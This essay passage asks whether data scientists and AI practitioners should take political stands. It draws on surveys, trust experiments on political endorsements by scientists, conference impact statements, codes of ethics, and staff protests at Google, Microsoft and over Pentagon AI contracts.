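### Knowledge, contribution and silence

One argument for taking positions is that practitioners know things the public doesn't. The team may be the only people who know that the tool works badly for defendants who have recently moved house, and commercial secrecy may stop anyone else from checking. This is a good reason to report the problem but a weaker reason to campaign, because someone can know the error rates without knowing whether a state should jail people based on forecasts.

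The holists described by Greene and colleagues think such knowledge gives practitioners duties like a doctor's. But a doctor can ask a patient what they want, while the team would be acting for a society whose members disagree about the tool. Holists could answer that facts and recommendations are hard to separate in practice. For example, a team member who has watched judges misread the scores during a pilot knows something about whether courts can use them responsibly, and advising courts not to use the tool yet may be the clearest way to tell them.

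Practitioners also help to cause what their systems do, which gives them a responsibility that bystanders don't have. This supports refusing the work more directly than it supports campaigning, because refusing ends the contribution. The usual objection, that somebody else will do the work, doesn't remove the reason to refuse, just as a getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that another driver was available. But if a replacement is available, as when two data scientists at AT&T declined a project and somebody else did it, that affects how much good a refusal does, and may mean that an objector could achieve more by staying and speaking.

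Finally, legislators may take the team's silence as approval, particularly if the vendor advertises its experts' credentials. This argument is about what an audience will infer, so it doesn't depend on Green's claim that neutrality is conservative. However, people also stay silent because they signed confidentiality agreements, fear for their jobs, or are undecided. If the profession expected every objector to speak, silence would look even more like consent, and undecided people would have to announce an opinion. A less demanding option would be for the team to state in the tool's documentation that building it was not a recommendation to use it.

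### Mandate, expertise and pressure on colleagues

Critics object that nobody elected data scientists. This objection is serious when practitioners hide a political aim in a system's design, or coordinate a refusal to overturn a law. It is much weaker against campaigning, because citizens don't need to be elected to argue and legislators still decide.

Critics can reply that officials may defer to experts more than to other citizens, even on subjects outside the experts' field. Training in statistics, for example, gives nobody special insight into punishment. But if people needed expertise to take political positions, hardly anyone could vote. The remedy is for practitioners to say when they are speaking as experts and when as citizens, though listeners may not remember the distinction.

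Political statements can also put pressure on colleagues who disagree. If most of the team signs a letter against the tool, the others have to sign too or reveal that they disagree, and one of the signatories may be their manager. Greene and colleagues' atomists feel that demands to take responsibility for society infringe on their freedom to pursue their own projects. But employers also put pressure on staff, and can dismiss them. A rule of silence would therefore protect colleagues who agree with management better than those who don't. Signing as individuals avoids speaking for anyone else, although people in a small office can still tell who hasn't signed.

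### How much data scientists already reflect

Barocas and Boyd (2017), in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, argue that data scientists do think about the consequences of their work, though calls for them to speak up often assume otherwise. The data scientists they interviewed constantly asked whether their data left people out, what error rate they could defend, and when a model that people could understand was worth a loss of accuracy. They saw this as part of doing their job well, and many said ethics was not their area when asked about it directly.

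One interviewee could not decide whether to record people's gender. He needed that information to check his model for gender bias, but if he recorded it he could no longer say that gender had played no part. A critic who only told him to care more about bias would not have helped him decide.

Barocas and Boyd also point out that some disputes are real conflicts between values. Even if the makers of COMPAS had thought harder about false positives, they might still have disagreed with their critics and preferred equal predictive accuracy.

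The essay gives few details of the interviews, and people tend to describe their own work as careful. The essay is also compatible with Birhane and colleagues' finding that influential papers rarely mentioned possible harms, because researchers can worry about harms without publishing their concerns. Barocas and Boyd also want data scientists to be more forthcoming about the small choices that shape their systems. Their objection is therefore a reason not to accuse practitioners of indifference, but it supports asking them to state more of what they know.

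*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) suggests why private reflection may not lead to action. Based on interviews with 25 industry researchers, it identifies four influences on whether they dealt with the effects of their research: their relationship with product teams, cultures that prized innovation and speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and a lack of support. Individual researchers cannot control most of these.

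### What AI researchers think they are responsible for

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers conducted in autumn 2019. A strong majority thought research institutions should check work for potential harms before publishing it. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a report on another survey, similarly found that AI professionals were more willing to do humanitarian work for the US Department of Defense than battlefield work. Many researchers therefore judge military projects by their use, rather than accepting or rejecting all of them.

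*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in summer 2024 according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Only 3% put existential risk first among their worries. A much larger group worried about how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. These answers may be out of date because AI has improved so much since 2024. They also don't show what researchers think they themselves should do, because someone can worry about misuse and still believe that preventing it is the government's job.

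*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on interviews with AI developers and others, at least some of which took place in 2023. Participants disagreed about who is responsible for making AI ethical. One described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", built by so many people that responsibility became diffuse. Some developers forcefully urged their peers to accept responsibility, while another participant expected market forces to make AI ethical.

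### What political statements do to trust

Du Bois argued for neutrality partly because he feared that scientists who took positions would lose the public's trust. Researchers can test that claim. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

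Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and impartial (by 0.63). When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

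Zhang measured the endorsement's effect on people who had just read about it and did not follow up with them later, so the effect may have faded. The effect was also two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had fully expected one.

*Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 6,281 participants, covering endorsements by several journals in 2020 and 2024. Trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives, so the loss of trust was not limited to committed supporters of the other candidate.

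Individual scientists also lose credibility when they seem partisan. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics, with political leanings based on real tweets. The table compares academics of each leaning with a politically neutral one.

| Academic's apparent politics | Change in credibility | Change in willingness to read their opinions |
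|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

Alabrese and colleagues replicated the main results with another 2,000 people. The averages don't show that Democrats rated Democratic-leaning and neutral scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. In another test, economists who merely shared research on a politically charged topic lost credibility with people whose views it contradicted. Practitioners can therefore also lose trust by stating a system's likely effects, even if they recommend nothing.

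Advocating a policy can make a scientist more credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) had 996 Dutch people read a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only information, and the other added statements such as "get rid of those garden tiles!" Readers found the professor more credible overall in the second version, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. The researchers chose gardens partly because the topic is relatively uncontroversial, so the result is weak evidence about more contested topics such as bail or immigration.

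Many people also say they want scientists to be involved in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. But people who support this advocacy may be imagining policies they agree with.

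Together, the studies suggest that supporting a party or candidate is much riskier than supporting an uncontroversial policy. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, distinguishes individuals, who may reasonably choose to be advocates, from institutions, whose authority depends on serving everyone. His own example shows that the two are hard to separate. In the 1980s, about 60% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed a petition, as individuals, against President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. Frank Press, then the Academy's president, told Pielke that he never commissioned a study of the plan because, after the petition, politicians would have dismissed it as biased.

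*Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement unless the benefits to science exceed the loss of public trust. This leaves out benefits to people outside science. If a data scientist's testimony kept a thousand people out of jail, it might be worth some loss of trust even if science gained nothing.

### Do the findings apply to AI practitioners?

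None of these experiments tested AI engineers. Cologna and colleagues told participants that scientists were people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things", so participants may not have thought of employees of technology companies. Alabrese and colleagues found that an academic's field made no significant difference to credibility, so their results probably apply to university researchers in machine learning. An AI conference that endorsed a presidential candidate would also have good reason to expect a reaction like the one *Nature* got.

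Engineers who criticise their own employer's product risk their jobs, which could make them more believable than a professor with a strong opinion. But they might also seem disgruntled or disloyal. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

The public seems to accept some limits set by companies. In a poll of 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026, published by ITIF (2026), 67% said that private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. The poll doesn't show whether people would trust a company's risk estimates more or less after it had taken a stand.

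### Impact statements and codes of ethics

Conferences have tried to make one of the four acts, stating likely effects, a routine part of publishing. NeurIPS began requiring a broader-impact statement in 2020, but replaced it in 2021 with a checklist on which authors report whether they discussed possible negative effects on society, along with many items about method. NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they give a reason. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who think nothing needs highlighting can use a standard sentence.

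The dispute was partly about what such rules were for. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, separate three concerns that people often confuse: whether the findings are reliable, whether the research itself harms anyone, and what happens when others apply it. A rule that helps with one can make another worse. For example, a method that protects the privacy of research subjects could enable a study whose results let companies invade other people's privacy. Defending the checklist because it exposes statistical errors therefore does not answer a researcher who objects to predicting social consequences.

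The current rules are milder than atomists feared. Researchers don't have to oppose anything, and can usually publish after saying they see no particular risk. Because the rules are mild, they may also achieve little. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) concludes that such measures have raised awareness, but researchers are still a long way from properly integrating social considerations into their work. It also mentions a scheme that tries to make funding depend on researchers' engagement with these questions. A review at the funding stage can still change the project, whereas conference reviewers see the work only after it is finished.

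Codes of ethics have a similar weakness. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. These participants' decisions did not differ noticeably from a control group's.

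The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code once doesn't change what they say they would do. But a code may be more useful to someone who has already decided what to do. An engineer who refuses to hide a tool's error rates can tell a manager that the profession forbids it, which may be safer than citing a personal conviction. The experiment did not test this use, and citing a code would work only if employers or courts took the code seriously.

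### Staff protests

The best-known protest by AI staff took place in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Two months later, Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer in Microsoft's AI division, interrupted a speech at the company's 50th anniversary to accuse Microsoft of supplying AI to the Israeli military for use in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed her, citing the disruption, and said she could have raised her concerns confidentially. In May the company said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

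In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed several of them. In September, Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other contracts with Israel continued.

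The protesters got part of what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. Smith credited the journalists, whose evidence suggested that the customer was breaking Microsoft's existing rules. The company could act on that evidence without accepting the protesters' wider view of the war, though the protests may have made the story harder to ignore.

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company itself refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits. The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do, which is a version of the objection from democratic mandate. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,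 and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said preserved similar limits.

In the poll ITIF published, taken shortly before that order, 47% of respondents said penalising Anthropic would be government overreach, and 29% said it was necessary for national security. Anthropic was declining to sell its own product for these purposes, and the government could look for another supplier. The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if Anthropic had tried to stop the military from using any AI for them. However, a refusal comes closer to a veto when fewer companies can build such models.

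### A statement signed by opponents

People who disagree sharply about AI could still sign the same public statement. For example, safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, could both sign a statement calling an AI company unsafe.

A statement like this is harder to dismiss as the work of one faction, which should make it more credible to people who distrust partisan scientists. But it is less useful as advice, because its signers may have opposing reasons for supporting it. A safety researcher might sign in the hope that the company will slow down, while an accelerationist might sign because the company's warnings about AI encourage regulation that would slow everyone down. A legislator who knows only that both signed can't tell whether to restrict the company.

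Calling the company's models unsafe means judging that their likelihood of causing serious harm is too high. Experts can estimate that likelihood, but people who accept the same estimate can disagree about whether it is too high. The reoffending team would face the same difficulty if its members signed a letter calling their tool unsafe. They would inform the legislature better by first giving the error rates and then explaining, each in their own name, why they consider those rates unacceptable.
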